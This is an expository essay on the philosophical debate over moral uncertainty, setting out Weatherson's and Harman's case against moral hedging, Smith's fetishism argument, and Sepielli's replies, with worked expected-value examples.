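# Andrew Sepielli and Brian Weatherson on moral hedging and moral fetishism

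## Moral uncertainty, hedging and the charge of fetishism

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about which moral claims are true. A person can know all the relevant facts about how a cow lives and dies and still not know whether it is wrong to eat beef. Some philosophers think such a person should hedge, which means giving weight even to moral views she thinks are probably false, according to how likely they are and how much would be at stake if they were true. Brian Weatherson, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, thinks this is a mistake, partly because of the motive it requires. He argues that someone who hedges has to care about rightness as such, and he calls that motive fetishistic, a word he takes from the philosopher Michael Smith. Andrew Sepielli, of the University of Toronto, has defended hedging against him. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman agrees with Weatherson that people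 should not hedge but argues for it from facts about blame.

Sepielli (2016), in *Moral Uncertainty and Fetishistic Motivation*, traces the question to Catholic theologians who distinguished an act's "material" sinfulness (roughly, whether it really is wrong) from its "formal" sinfulness (whether the agent sins in doing it). Rigorists held that an act is a formal sin if there is any chance that it is a material one, while Laxists held that it is not a formal sin if there is any chance that it is not a material one. Other theologians took positions in between. All three groups assumed that the chances mattered somehow, as did most of the philosophers who revived the subject around the end of the twentieth century. Weatherson and Harman reject this assumption.

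### Facts, morals and two senses of "should"

In *Running Risks Morally*, Weatherson (2014) compares two people who each run some risk of killing a creature that matters morally. A driver who habitually runs red lights is unsure about the facts. She knows that the people she might hit matter, but she does not know whether she will hit anyone. A hesitant meat-eater is unsure about morality, since she knows that her dinner requires killing a cow but does not know how much the cow matters. Weatherson condemns the driver for the risk she runs, even if she never hurts anybody, but he refuses to condemn the meat-eater on the same ground.

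Doubts about a single practice can be factual or moral. Suppose someone is sure that it is gravely wrong to kill anything with a soul, and thinks that cows may have souls. Her doubt is about what cows are like, so her position is like the driver's, and Weatherson grants that she acts immorally if she eats the steak. He says he has no good evidence about how much of the ordinary worry over eating meat is factual in this way.

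The dispute also presupposes a distinction between two senses of "should". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* illustrates it with a case from the philosopher Frank Jackson. Jill, a doctor, has a patient with a minor skin complaint and three drugs to choose from. Drug A will very probably relieve the complaint without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but Jill cannot tell which. She objectively should prescribe whichever of B and C is the cure, because what she objectively should do depends on how things are. She subjectively should prescribe A, because what she subjectively should do depends on her beliefs, her evidence or the probabilities.

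Expected value is one way to make the second verdict precise. It is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. The encyclopedia entry gives a complete cure a value of 100, a partial cure 90 and death −100. B and C each have an expected value of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0, while A's is 90. The case is also a counterexample to a simpler rule, that one subjectively should do whatever is most likely to be objectively right. Jill knows that A is not the objectively right drug, but she should still prescribe it.

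Weatherson and Harman do not dispute this account of uncertainty about drugs, but they deny that there is a further, important "should" that depends on how probable different moral views are.

### Martha's dinner

Weatherson's main example of moral risk is Martha, who is choosing between steak and tofu and prefers steak. She has studied the biology and the philosophy and concluded that eating steak is not wrong, but she has some doubts, as with any philosophical conclusion. Weatherson stipulates that her conclusion is correct, and that she is certain, also correctly, that eating tofu is permissible. Her only motive for ordering tofu would be to guard against the possibility, which she thinks rather unlikely, that eating steak is wrong. So if she does anything wrong in eating the steak, it can only be that she is reckless in taking that moral risk.

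Weatherson gives no numbers for the case, so the ones here are invented to show how hedging works. Martha has a credence (a degree of confidence from 0 to 1) of 0.9 that eating steak is permissible. If it is, the pleasure of the meal makes it slightly better than eating tofu. She has a credence of 0.1 that eating steak is gravely wrong.

| | Steak is permissible (0.9) | Steak is gravely wrong (0.1) | Expected value |
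|---|---|---|---|
| Eat steak | 1 | −100 | −9.1 |
| Eat tofu | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The expected moral value of ordering the steak is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−100) = 0.9 − 10 = −9.1. If Martha maximises expected moral value, she therefore orders the tofu, although she is ninety per cent sure that there is nothing wrong with the steak. The exact figure of −100 matters little, because with these credences tofu has the higher expected value whenever the possible wrong is more than nine times as bad as the pleasure is good. If the values stay as they are, steak has the higher expected value only when her credence that it is wrong is below 1 in 101.

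Harman (2015) attacks this way of thinking in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, but she illustrates its appeal well. Her opening example has the same ninety-to-ten split, between a minor moral requirement and a deep moral wrong, and she compares the cautious agent to a homeowner who buys fire insurance. The homeowner believes the house will not burn down. If it doesn't, the premium is lost, but buying the policy was still reasonable.

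The sum does rely on a contentious assumption, that a single scale can measure both the pleasure of a meal and the wrongness of killing a cow. The difficulty grows when someone is uncertain between whole moral theories. Harman imagines someone torn between utilitarianism and Kantianism who could push one person in front of a train to save five. To compute an expected value, this person must know whether letting five die is as bad, if utilitarianism is true, as killing one is if Kantianism is true. Brian Hedden also rejects hedging, largely because he thinks nobody can answer such questions. The arguments from motive and from blame don't depend on his, and would still need an answer even if someone constructed a good common scale.

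### Uncertaintism and normative externalism

Harman coined the name "uncertaintism" for the view she opposes, and Sepielli adopted it for his own. An uncertaintist holds that what one should do, in some important sense, depends on the probabilities of moral views. Sepielli had found this obvious. He thinks that people need norms to guide them when they are unsure, including about morality, and that only norms sensitive to moral uncertainty can do this.

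Uncertaintism is broader than hedging. Some philosophers have proposed that a morally uncertain person should act on the theory she finds most probable and disregard the rest. They are uncertaintists, because their rule selects a theory by its probability, but they would let Martha eat her steak. Hedging also requires attention to the stakes and to less probable theories.

Sepielli's probabilities are what he calls epistemic probabilities, the sense of "chance" in "there is some chance that this view is correct", though it would be natural to read them as the agent's own credences. Sepielli (2017), in *How Moral Uncertaintism Can Be Both True and Interesting*, explains the idea by comparison with ordinary belief. Someone who believes that it is raining guides herself by the rule "if it is raining, take an umbrella", not "if I believe that it is raining, take an umbrella". In the same way,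 a person with a little confidence in a moral view guides herself by the thought that there is a slight chance it is true. That thought expresses her confidence but does not report it. Epistemic probability and credence can differ, since a man may be quite confident of a moral view that has no real chance of being right. Martha has done her reading, so treating them as equal makes little difference in her case.

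Weatherson's opposing view is normative externalism. He holds that the most important standards for judging acts and beliefs do not depend on what the agent thinks those standards are, or on what her evidence suggests they are. Martha may eat the steak because eating it is permissible, not because she is nearly sure that it is. Being nearly sure of a false moral view would not make acting on that view permissible, so normative externalism differs from the advice to trust one's best moral guess, though the two are easily confused. Harman calls her own position actualism. She holds that a person's moral beliefs and credences are usually irrelevant to how that person subjectively should act, though the person's beliefs about the non-moral facts matter a great deal.

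Normative externalism is different from motivational externalism, the view that a moral judgement need not itself motivate the person who makes it. On that view, someone could sincerely judge an act wrong and, without being irrational, feel no pull against it. Motivational internalists deny this. Their debate is about psychology and the nature of moral judgement, whereas Weatherson's thesis is about which standards people answer to. The two are easy to confuse here because Smith devised the fetishism argument to attack motivational externalism, and Weatherson uses it to defend normative externalism. Weatherson takes no side in the motivational debate.

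### Smith's argument in *The Moral Problem*

Smith's argument in *The Moral Problem* (1994) depends on an ambiguity in the phrase "wants to do what is right". Lillehammer (1997), in *Smith on Moral Fetishism*, explains the ambiguity with W. V. Quine's example "I want a sloop". On what philosophers call the *de re* reading ("about the thing"), the speaker wants a particular boat. On the *de dicto* reading ("about what is said"), he just wants to own a sloop, with no particular one in mind.

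Moral motives divide in the same way. A person with *de re* moral motivation wants the things that in fact make acts right, such as a friend's welfare or keeping a promise, and need not be thinking about rightness at all. A person with *de dicto* moral motivation wants to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be. Zhang (2021) points out in *Why de dicto desires are fetishistic* that one can have this desire with no idea of what the right thing is.

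Smith starts from the observation, which he expects everyone to accept, that people's motivation ordinarily changes when their moral judgements do. *Moral Motivation*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of someone who judges that she ought to keep a promise rather than help a stranger. She is ordinarily somewhat motivated to keep it, and if she changes her mind about which comes first, her motivation shifts too. Smith claims that this happens reliably in a good and strong-willed person. His own example is a voter who has always supported the libertarians. When a friend persuades him that it is right to vote for the social democrats, he becomes motivated to do so.

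Smith explains the change with what he calls the practicality requirement, the principle that anyone who judges that an act is right is either motivated to do it or practically irrational, for instance through weakness of will. If the voter is rational, the new judgement brings a new desire to vote for the social democrats. That desire is direct, meaning that it does not derive from a more general wish to be moral.

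Motivational externalists cannot say this, because on their view the judgement alone doesn't guarantee any motivation. They have to explain the voter's new motivation by his desires. His old *de re* desire to vote for the libertarians can't explain it, since that desire could easily outlast the judgement that went with it. But if he also had a *de dicto* desire to do whatever is right, and now believes that voting for the social democrats is right, he will acquire a derived desire to vote for them. Smith concludes that externalists must accept this explanation, and that it misdescribes good people, who care directly about honesty, their children and friends, justice and so on. To be moved only by the thought of doing right is, in the words that Weatherson quotes, "a fetish or moral vice, not the one and only moral virtue".

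The main example behind the charge of fetishism is a man who can save either his wife or a stranger. He wants to save his wife only because he wants to do what is right and believes that saving her is right. Most people would think that something had gone wrong with him as a husband. Lillehammer describes such a person as someone whose only basic moral desire is to do whatever is right, and who wants to do each particular right act only as a means to satisfying that desire. This is an extreme case, and it leaves open what to say about a person who loves his wife and also wants to do what is right.

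Lillehammer finds two gaps in the argument. First, the husband never changes his moral views, so his case shows little about what should move a good person who has just changed hers, which is what Smith set out to explain. Second, externalists can explain this in other ways. They can accept that a new moral belief sometimes produces a new direct desire, and deny only that a person must be irrational when it doesn't. The second gap is serious for Smith, who concludes that motivational externalism is false. It matters less for Weatherson, who needs the claim that the *de dicto* desire is a bad one but not the claim that externalists are committed to it.

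Smith was criticising a theory of moral motivation, not writing about hedging. Nobody in his central example is in doubt, since the voter goes from one settled judgement to another. He took up uncertain moral judgements in a separate 2002 paper. Weatherson extends Smith's argument to people like Martha, and acknowledges that Smith was arguing for "a somewhat different conclusion".

### The order of the exchange

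Weatherson presented his paper at a conference in 2013 and published it in *Philosophical Studies* in 2014. He thanks Sepielli and Harman for suggestions that improved the paper, and he draws on Harman's chapter, which came out in *Oxford Studies in Metaethics* in 2015. Sepielli replied to Weatherson in *Philosophical Studies* in 2016 and directed the same objections at Hedden, who had endorsed the fetishism argument briefly. By then Sepielli had also drafted his reply to Harman, which appeared in 2017, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists it under 2018.

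Weatherson (2019) developed the position at book length in *Normative Externalism*, which covers both ethics and the theory of knowledge. He describes it there as "a fairly simple, and fairly extreme, position" (quoted in Russell's 2020 review of the book). The position had become more extreme on one point since his 2014 paper. In the paper, he criticised as a hypocrite a person who mistakenly believes that eating meat is wrong but eats it anyway for the taste. In the book, he argues against the idea that hypocrisy is a vice.

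## Weatherson's argument against hedging

Weatherson admits that his view is unintuitive and begins with the strongest case he can make against it. Carla is baking a cake for a fundraiser and reaches for an unmarked bottle. She is pretty sure it contains sweetening syrup, but she had arsenic in a similar bottle last week and isn't certain she threw it out. The bottle does contain syrup. Weatherson agrees with his opponents that adding it to the cake would still be seriously wrong.

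Martha seems to be in a similar position with her steak, and so does Agnes, who is twelve weeks pregnant and wants an abortion. Agnes has studied the medical and philosophical literature and concluded, correctly in Weatherson's story, that abortion at this stage is permissible, but like Martha she has some doubts. If Carla should play safe, it is natural to think that Martha and Agnes should too.

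### The "Might" Argument

Weatherson sets out this line of thought as an argument with a gap in it:

1. Eating steak might be wrong for Martha, and having an abortion might be wrong for Agnes.
2. Eating vegetables is definitely permissible for Martha, and continuing the pregnancy is for Agnes.
3. (Missing premise.)
4. So Martha should not eat the steak, and Agnes should not have the abortion.

He thinks nothing can fill the gap. He compares himself to someone who rejects Pascal's Wager, the argument that one should believe in God because of what is at stake if God exists. Such a person can still believe in God for other reasons, and Weatherson likewise leaves room for other arguments against eating meat. He is also not targeting arguments about the law, where there is no safe option, since a legislator who bans abortion may be interfering with people's liberty without good reason. Martha's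 case is a clearer example of a safe option than Agnes's, which is open to question. Weatherson notes that Agnes may have a duty not to make her own life much worse, and Sepielli thinks continuing a pregnancy could plausibly be the riskier choice.

The simplest candidate for the missing premise is a principle that Weatherson calls ProbWrong. According to ProbWrong, it is wrong to choose an option that might be wrong when the other option is definitely permissible. Suppose that Martha is certain of this principle. She is almost certain that eating meat is permissible for her now, she is certain that eating vegetables is, and she knows that she has these attitudes. She can therefore deduce from ProbWrong that eating meat is wrong for her now. So she should be certain that it is wrong, but she is almost certain that it is permissible, which makes her attitudes incoherent.

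A believer in ProbWrong who knows her own beliefs can coherently be certain that eating meat is permissible or certain that it is wrong, but she cannot coherently be unsure to any degree. Weatherson finds this absurd, because the ethics of eating meat is a hard question and a person can coherently be unsure of the answer.

The deduction depends on using "wrong" in the same sense throughout. If Martha thinks eating meat might be objectively wrong and concludes it is subjectively wrong, she can be sure of her conclusion and still doubt that eating meat is objectively wrong. Jill, the doctor with three drugs, was in much the same position when she prescribed a drug she knew was not the best one. Most defenders of moral caution use two different terms. Ted Lockhart, for example, defended something like the principle that it is irrational to do what might be wrong when the alternative definitely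 isn't. Weatherson doubts that Martha is irrational, and he suspects that principles like Lockhart's get their appeal from ProbWrong. But he declines to refute them one at a time, which he compares to Whack-a-Mole. Instead, he attacks the comparison with Carla, because he thinks it persuades people that there must be some such principle.

Sepielli agrees that the gap can't be filled, but for a different reason. "Wrong" and "permissible" are all-or-nothing terms, and he thinks nobody can work out what Martha subjectively should do without knowing how wrong eating steak might be and how strong the reasons for eating it are. So the failure of the "Might" Argument doesn't refute hedging by expected value. Weatherson's claim about motives is a more serious objection to such hedging, because it would count against any rule for acting on the probabilities of moral views.

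### Six cases

To make this claim, Weatherson adds three people whose own welfare is at stake. Ricky is in the same position as Carla, except that he will eat the cake himself. Weatherson assumes that it is irrational to take serious risks with one's own welfare for no compensating gain, so Ricky should leave the syrup out.

Bob's colleague, influenced by the philosopher G. E. Moore, thinks that only personal love and the appreciation of beauty matter to a person's welfare. Bob is pretty sure this is false, but he respects his colleague and is not certain. In the example, Bob is right, and welfare consists of health, happiness and friendship. Visual art doesn't move Bob, and he has learned all he can from it. He could visit a gallery on his way home without giving anything up, but he takes a slightly more direct route instead.

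Bruce would enjoy the gallery, though not as much as playing video games with his friends. He worries slightly that John Stuart Mill was right to distinguish higher pleasures from lower ones, in which case the gallery might be better for him even though he would enjoy it a little less. He plays the video games anyway. Weatherson thinks that both men are perfectly rational.

| | Unsure about a fact | Unsure about what has value |
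|---|---|---|
| Own welfare at stake | Ricky | Bob, Bruce |
| Morality at stake | Carla | Martha, Agnes |

Those who think that Martha should play safe compare her with Carla, in the same row. Weatherson compares her with Bob and Bruce, in the same column, because of the motives they would need to play safe. Bruce would get more pleasure from the video games and would learn nothing new at the gallery, so his only reason to go would be that it might increase his welfare. He would have to care about welfare as such, over and above the things that make it up. Weatherson calls this perverse. Martha doesn't value the cow's interests above her dinner, and Weatherson stipulates that she need not. To turn down the steak, she would have to care about morality as such, which is the motive that Smith called a fetish. Carla doesn't need this kind of motive, because she can leave out the syrup for the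 sake of the people who will eat the cake.

Weatherson thinks a person can have doubts about something's value without changing how much she values it, so Martha's slight doubt need not make her care slightly about the cow. He adapts a case from the philosopher Lara Buchak. Annie is close to her brother Jack and gets evidence that makes it slightly more likely that he did something horrible. She would not value the relationship if he had done it, but she can become a little more suspicious and still value it exactly as much as before. The example shows that a small change in credence need not change what a person cares about, though it doesn't rule out Martha coming to care a little about the cow.

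### Two readings of "might undermine his welfare"

There is an argument against Bob that parallels the one against Martha. The gallery might greatly increase his welfare, because appreciating beauty might be a key part of it, and skipping the gallery gains him almost nothing. If it is irrational to do what might seriously undermine one's welfare for no compensating gain, Bob is irrational. Weatherson replies that this last principle has two readings:

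- Bob's welfare consists of certain things, and it is irrational for him to do what might undermine those things for no compensating gain.
- It is irrational for Bob to do what might undermine his welfare, whatever that turns out to be, for no compensating gain.

Weatherson finds the first reading plausible, and on that reading Bob is rational, because skipping the gallery doesn't risk his health, happiness or friendships. The argument works only on the second reading, on which Bob must protect anything that might be part of his welfare. Weatherson thinks this principle is much stronger and much less plausible.

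The distinction is real, but it doesn't explain why Ricky should be cautious and Bob need not be. Ricky's bottle actually contains syrup, so if we described his choice by what is in the bottle, he would not be running a risk either. Weatherson considers the bottle as it appears to Ricky, but welfare as it actually is. His opponents want to know why the two kinds of ignorance should be treated differently. The two readings only restate that difference, so the reason has to come from the claim about motives.

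Bob's case may also seem easy because so little is at stake. Even if his colleague is right, one evening at a gallery probably doesn't matter very much, whereas Martha might be doing something gravely wrong. A closer parallel would be someone who is ninety per cent sure that only the quality of her experiences matters to her welfare. She could spend the rest of her life attached to a machine, like the one Robert Nozick imagined, that would make her experiences slightly more pleasant. If she does and her theory is false, she will have given up her friends and her work for an illusion. Plugging herself in seems rash even if her theory happens to be true. Weatherson could insist that she is rational, but this is much less obvious than his verdict on Bob, so it gives him a weaker basis for a verdict on Martha.

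Bob risks only his own good. People usually have more freedom to neglect their own interests than those of others, so someone could excuse Bob and still object to the risk Martha takes with the cow.

### Where Weatherson allows caution

Weatherson accepts that people should be cautious about non-moral facts that bear on morality, such as whether a cow has a soul. He also allows caution about thick moral features, such as cowardice or free-riding, which are partly descriptive, unlike the thin features of rightness and wrongness. A person can reasonably refrain from something because it might be cowardly, even if it turns out not to be. Weatherson even allows motives as general as avoiding a breach of the Golden Rule or of Kant's categorical imperative, but he denies that an act's wrongness could be a further motive. Sepielli will argue that allowing such general motives undermines Weatherson's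 case.

A thick feature such as cowardice can count against an act without being decisive. It might be cowardly to eat meat and leave the killing to someone else, and Weatherson grants that this is a reason not to do it. He thinks the reason is weak, because this sort of cowardice is not an especially bad vice and meat-eating probably isn't an instance of it. But he has no general objection to arguments that appeal to the risk of a particular vice. In earlier versions of the paper, he tried to answer Alexander Guerrero's argument for vegetarianism, but he gave up because the argument might rely only on risks of this kind.

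He uses the same distinctions to answer an example from the philosopher D. Moller. Frank, the dean of a medical school, must choose between two ways of carrying out research. Plan A involves slightly less paperwork than plan B. All ten members of his ethics committee think B is permissible, but four think A would be a moral catastrophe. Frank chooses A to save himself the paperwork. His choice seems very bad, and Moller takes this to show that moral risk matters.

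Weatherson replies that a dean has a duty to consider his committee's advice, whatever he thinks. The four members also presumably object to something A involves, and if Frank doesn't know what it is, he is taking a factual risk. To remove these complications, Weatherson supposes that Frank and the committee know all the relevant facts about both plans and agree that A's only flaw is that it violates the categorical imperative. The four dissenters are Kantians who think they can answer the best recent objections to Kant. Weatherson thinks their opinion should not matter to Frank at all in this version.

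The revised case is persuasive, but besides removing the factual uncertainty, it turns the dissenters' worry into a dispute about moral theory with no obvious victim. A better test would be a case in which everyone knows exactly what A would do to the research subjects and four members think it would wrong the subjects. Weatherson briefly considers something like this and says that authorising the plan for convenience would show "a striking lack of character and judgment", but a defender of hedging could say the same.

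Weatherson distinguishes two claims about motives. The weaker one is that rightness and wrongness as such should not be a person's only motives. He thinks this is enough to defeat the "Might" Argument, because other considerations may then outweigh the concern for rightness. The stronger claim, which he also believes, is that rightness and wrongness as such should not be among a person's motives at all. He admits that this claim seems implausible at first and that his replies to some objections, including those about moral inquiry and conscience, are not fully satisfactory.

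Weatherson probably needs the stronger claim to answer Sepielli. Someone who hedges by expected value can care about rightness as one thing among many and can eat the steak when the moral risk is small enough, so the weaker claim gives her no reason to stop hedging.

### Four options and a regress

Another objection to normative externalism is that telling people to do the right thing gives no guidance to those who don't know what is right. Weatherson replies, drawing on Harman, that rules for moral uncertainty have the same problem, because philosophers disagree about which rule is correct.

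Weatherson imagines an agent with four options, A, B, C and D. A is right, but she thinks it would be horrible and does not consider it. She has a credence of 0.5 in moral theory X, 0.1 in Y and 0.4 in Z. The theories give the other options the values below, where a negative number means the option is impermissible.

| Option | X (0.5) | Y (0.1) | Z (0.4) | Probability that it is permissible | Expected value |
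|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0 | 0 | −20 | 0.6 | −8 |
| C | 0 | −30 | −10 | 0.5 | −7 |
| D | −1 | −5 | 0 | 0.4 | −1 |

The expected value of D is 0.5 × (−1) + 0.1 × (−5) + 0.4 × 0 = −1. The archived text of the paper gives −2, which doesn't change the ranking.

Lockhart's rule is to choose the option most likely to be permissible, which is B. Sepielli's 2009 rule is to maximise expected moral value, which favours D. Each rule ranks the other's choice last. The agent has read both philosophers and can't decide between them, so she adopts a third rule, which is to avoid any option that a plausible theory of this kind ranks last. She therefore chooses C, which neither Lockhart nor Sepielli recommends. She could doubt the third rule too, and would then need a fourth.

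Weatherson concludes that "every theorist has to be a little bit externalist", since any theory will at some point judge people by a standard they may sincerely reject. He would prefer this standard to concern what is really valuable rather than a technical question about how to handle uncertainty.

The regress is a serious problem for anyone who wants a standard that depends entirely on the agent's own views. It is less serious for someone who thinks people should maximise expected moral value whether or not they believe they should. She is an externalist about her rule for uncertainty, but she still hedges. Sepielli acknowledges the threat of a regress in his reply to Weatherson, and in *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty* he counts this higher-level uncertainty among the most serious worries about uncertaintism.

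In *Who's Afraid of Normative Externalism?* (2022), Zoë Johnson King asks what someone should do if she is unsure both which moral theory is true and whether her moral uncertainty is morally relevant.

Weatherson's reply also does not answer the original complaint. Russell presses the complaint with an example from *Normative Externalism*, in which pranksters will prank Vicky and a hundred other people unless Zania pranks Vicky herself. Weatherson says that Zania should prank Vicky if consequentialism is true and should not if the rival deontological theory is true, and that there is nothing more to say. Russell objects that this gives Zania no guidance.

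### The case in *Normative Externalism*

In the book Weatherson challenges the more general idea that moral and factual uncertainty deserve similar treatment, which he calls symmetry. In the third chapter he collects intuitive differences between the two. One is that people feel differently about their past failings when these came from moral rather than factual ignorance.

A second difference appears in cases like Jill's, where the agent knows that the safe option is not the best. Russell describes one in which a woman's friend wants an abortion, and the woman is unsure whether it would be like killing a small child. She can help her friend, report her to the authorities or do nothing. Doing nothing avoids both the risk of being an accomplice to murder and the risk of betraying her friend for no good reason. Weatherson thinks that she should nevertheless help or report her friend, whichever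 is actually right. The philosopher Claire Field also examines such cases in *Recklessness and Uncertainty* and argues that the difference between moral and factual uncertainty is only apparent.

A third difference concerns fetishism. Weatherson claims that moral ignorance, unlike factual ignorance, leads to bad action only in someone who also wants to do what is right, whatever that is. He thinks people should not have this desire. Presumably, someone who cares directly about other people can treat them well even if her moral theory is wrong. Weatherson rejects most defences of the desire and thinks the plausible ones do not support the popular forms of internalism. He also returns in this chapter to welfare, thick and thin motives, and Moller's example.

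In the fourth chapter, Weatherson argues against symmetry without relying on fetishism. A man might have false moral principles and also misunderstand what they require, so that he violates both the correct principles and his own while believing that he is living up to his own. If all kinds of ignorance deserve the same treatment, his ignorance of what his principles require should count in his favour. Weatherson argues that nothing plausible can be said in favour of such a person, so symmetry can't hold for every kind of ignorance. Without a general symmetry, he thinks, there is no good reason to expect one between moral and factual ignorance. A defender of hedging could reply that there might be special reasons to treat those two alike.

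Weatherson therefore relies less on fetishism in the book than he did in the paper, and the fourth chapter's argument does not depend on Sepielli being wrong about motives. Weatherson's published summaries of the two chapters do not mention Sepielli, and Russell's review does not discuss fetishism.

### Sepielli's reconstruction

Sepielli was replying to the 2014 paper. He points out that Weatherson could have argued more simply that hedging requires a bad motive and that any norm that people can follow only from a bad motive is false. Weatherson argues by analogy instead, and Sepielli reconstructs the analogy with seven premises:

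1. It is false that Bob should, as a matter of prudence, hedge against theories of welfare that he thinks are probably wrong.
2. If Bob hedged in this way, he would have to be moved by well-being as such.
3. It is bad to be moved by well-being as such.
4. If Martha acted on any uncertaintist norm, she would have to be moved by morality as such. *Sepielli denies this.*
5. It is bad to be moved by morality as such. *Sepielli denies that this is so in the way Weatherson needs.*
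6. If premises 2 to 5 are true, Martha's case is like Bob's in the right way. *Sepielli attacks the assumption behind this step.*
7. If Martha's case is like Bob's in the right way, and the norm for Bob is false, then all moral uncertaintist norms are false.

It follows that all moral uncertaintist norms are false. The sixth premise rests on the assumption that a bad motive for following a norm shows that the norm is false. Weatherson never states this assumption, but Sepielli thinks he is committed to it. Bob and Martha may be alike in many ways that have no bearing on what either of them should do, and the similarity of their motives is also irrelevant unless bad motives can show that a norm is false.

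## Whether a hedger cares about rightness as such, and whether that is bad

Sepielli argues in *Moral Uncertainty and Fetishistic Motivation* that Martha could turn down the steak without caring about morality as such. The cow's suffering could move her directly, and so could the thought that killing a cow might be something like murder.

### Caring a little about the cow

Suppose someone has a credence of 0.5 that people have moral reasons not to cause animal suffering. Sepielli thinks she can have an intrinsic desire not to cause it, though probably a weaker one than if she were certain. The strength of her desire will also depend on her norm for dealing with uncertainty. A risk-averse hedger and a risk-neutral one could agree on how likely each moral theory is and still differ in how much the suffering moves them. But both ultimately want the animal not to suffer.

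Weatherson says that Martha does not value the cow's interests over her dinner. Sepielli suspects that this seems to settle the matter only because valuing, like believing, sounds all-or-nothing. It would be odd for Martha to drive to a shop that she doesn't believe is open, but it makes sense if she thinks the shop might be open. People are also often unsure how much something matters rather than whether it does. Members of a medical review board may be certain that patients' autonomy and well-being both matter, but not know how to weigh one against the other. If they hedge, it is natural to say that they care about autonomy and well-being.

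Smith, who made the original charge of fetishism, seems to agree with Sepielli about this. In a 2002 paper, he held that how strongly a moral judgement motivates a rational person depends on its importance (how morally significant the person judges the act to be) and its certitude (how confident the person is). If motivation were the product of the two, a credence of 0.1 that the cow matters enormously would move Martha as much as certainty that it matters a tenth as much. Sepielli reports that Smith did not think motivation from uncertain judgements was any more fetishistic than motivation from certain ones. Anyone who disagrees needs a theory on which people can care directly about others when they are sure of their moral views, but only about rightness when they are unsure.

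If someone asked Martha why she wasn't eating the steak, she would probably say that eating it would be very wrong if the cow's interests turned out to matter. Although this sounds like a worry about wrongness, Sepielli argues that she may still be moved by the cow's interests. If she simply gave those interests as her reason, she would imply that she fully believes they are a reason, which is hard to defend if she has only a low credence in it. So the most informative answer she can give is one that mentions her uncertainty, and she may come to describe her motive to herself in the same way.

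Weatherson can hardly object to this kind of explanation, because he uses it himself. Some people make great sacrifices and say they did so because it was right. He has to say that they were really moved by something else they valued, such as freedom or keeping a promise, even if they could not put it into words. He admits that this is awkward, but points out that people don't have perfect access to their own motives, and this point applies to Martha too.

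### Annie and her brother

Weatherson's best reply is the example of Annie, who becomes slightly more suspicious of her brother Jack but values their relationship as much as before. He introduced it to answer the charge that Martha is a hypocrite. He thinks it is hypocritical to do something one disvalues, and perhaps to do something one believes is less valuable, but not to do something when one merely has some credence that it is less valuable. The example is also relevant to Sepielli's proposal, since Martha might have doubts about eating steak and still feel nothing for the cow.

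However, Sepielli only needs it to be possible for a hedger to care about the cow, and the example doesn't rule that out. Weatherson also says that small changes in credence often shouldn't change what one values. This is plausible for Annie, but perhaps only because she owes Jack some loyalty and shouldn't stop caring about him as soon as she hears a bad rumour. Martha owes no such loyalty to the view that cows don't matter. Annie is also unsure about what Jack did, not about whether it would be horrible, so her case doesn't show that moral doubts in particular should leave people's concerns unchanged.

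The example leaves a problem for Sepielli. If Martha has the doubts but doesn't care about the cow at all, a hedging norm still applies to her, but concern for the cow can't be her motive for following it.

### Murder, severe wronging and rights

Martha might instead act on a thick moral feature. Weatherson allows this, but thinks that other considerations easily outweigh the risk of a minor vice such as cowardice. Sepielli replies that vices are not the only thick features. Martha might want to avoid doing something tantamount to murder, and the reasons against murder are much harder to outweigh than the reasons against a little cowardice. Or she might want to avoid severely wronging the cow, which differs from simply doing wrong because it is done to a particular individual. Sepielli says he took himself to have these motives when he first came to accept uncertaintism.

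Some thick features can't be outweighed. Judith Jarvis Thomson distinguished infringing a right from violating it. A person infringes a right if she does something that someone else has a right that she not do. This can be justified, for instance if she trespasses to fetch help in an emergency. She violates the right only if infringing it is also wrong, so by definition nothing can justify violating a right.

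Weatherson could answer that because violating rights implies wrongness, anyone who wants to avoid violating rights must also want to avoid wrongness, which is fetishistic. Sepielli objects that the same reasoning would make it fetishistic to want to avoid cowardice. Most thick features, including most virtues and vices, imply that there are reasons for or against an act, and Weatherson would also regard concern for reasons as such as fetishistic.

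Weatherson could argue that Martha already knows what happens to the cow and is unsure only whether killing it is wrong in the way that murder is, so calling it "murder" adds nothing to her motive. But the same is true of his own example, since a person can know everything about how she leaves the slaughter to others and still wonder whether this is cowardly. Weatherson also accepts the Golden Rule as a motive, partly because people use it to teach morality to children. Wanting not to wrong the cow seems at least as closely connected to what matters as wanting to follow the Golden Rule.

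Weatherson could still say that Martha's credence is too low for the risk of something like murder to matter much. But he would then be weighing how bad the act might be against how likely it is to be that bad, which is how hedgers reason. Once he allows thick features as motives, he has little basis for objecting to the hedger's method, though he can still dispute her estimates. His fetishism objection still applies to someone who thinks an act might be wrong but has no idea what would make it wrong.

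### Caring about rightness only when unsure

Suppose that Martha does act purely out of concern for rightness. In the passage Weatherson quotes, Smith criticises people who care about "just one thing". Sepielli points out that a hedger need not be like this. She can act directly out of love, honesty or fairness when she is confident about what matters, and aim at rightness itself only when she is unsure. He finds this an attractive way to be.

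This may be too narrow a reading of Smith. In *One Thought Too Few*, Aboodi (2016) reports a conversation in which Smith seemed to confirm that his argument relied on a broader claim, that acting from a *de dicto* moral motive is always less virtuous than acting from direct concern for what makes the act right. Smith had written in 1996 that the *de dicto* motive alienates people from the things that matter most. But his example of the husband doesn't establish the broader claim, because the husband could have saved his wife out of love, and Martha may not have a better motive available to her.

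Weatherson replied to this sort of objection that if rightness is only one of a person's concerns, the others might outweigh it. Sepielli answers that his hedger doesn't have competing motives on the same occasion. He also suggests, with help from a referee, how Weatherson could turn the reply into a dilemma. If a hedger cares only about rightness when she hedges, she is a fetishist. If other motives compete with it, her judgement about what she subjectively should do doesn't fully determine her motivation, and she is irrational by the hedger's own standards. Sepielli's hedger avoids this irrationality by caring only about rightness on those occasions, so Sepielli has to show that this is not a bad motive when she is unsure.

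### Leaps of faith

Sepielli puts his defence as a question to Weatherson and Hedden: "What do you want from me?!" He asks what an uncertain person could do that would show a better motive, if acting on a norm for moral uncertainty shows a bad one. He thinks her only alternative is what he calls a leap of faith, an action that no norm fully guides. Someone who takes such a leap acts despite knowing that she is unsure, which seems reckless by her own standards. Sepielli had also argued in a 2014 magazine article that a person who consciously does this implicitly accepts a norm about what to do when unsure. If so, she might as well choose her norm explicitly.

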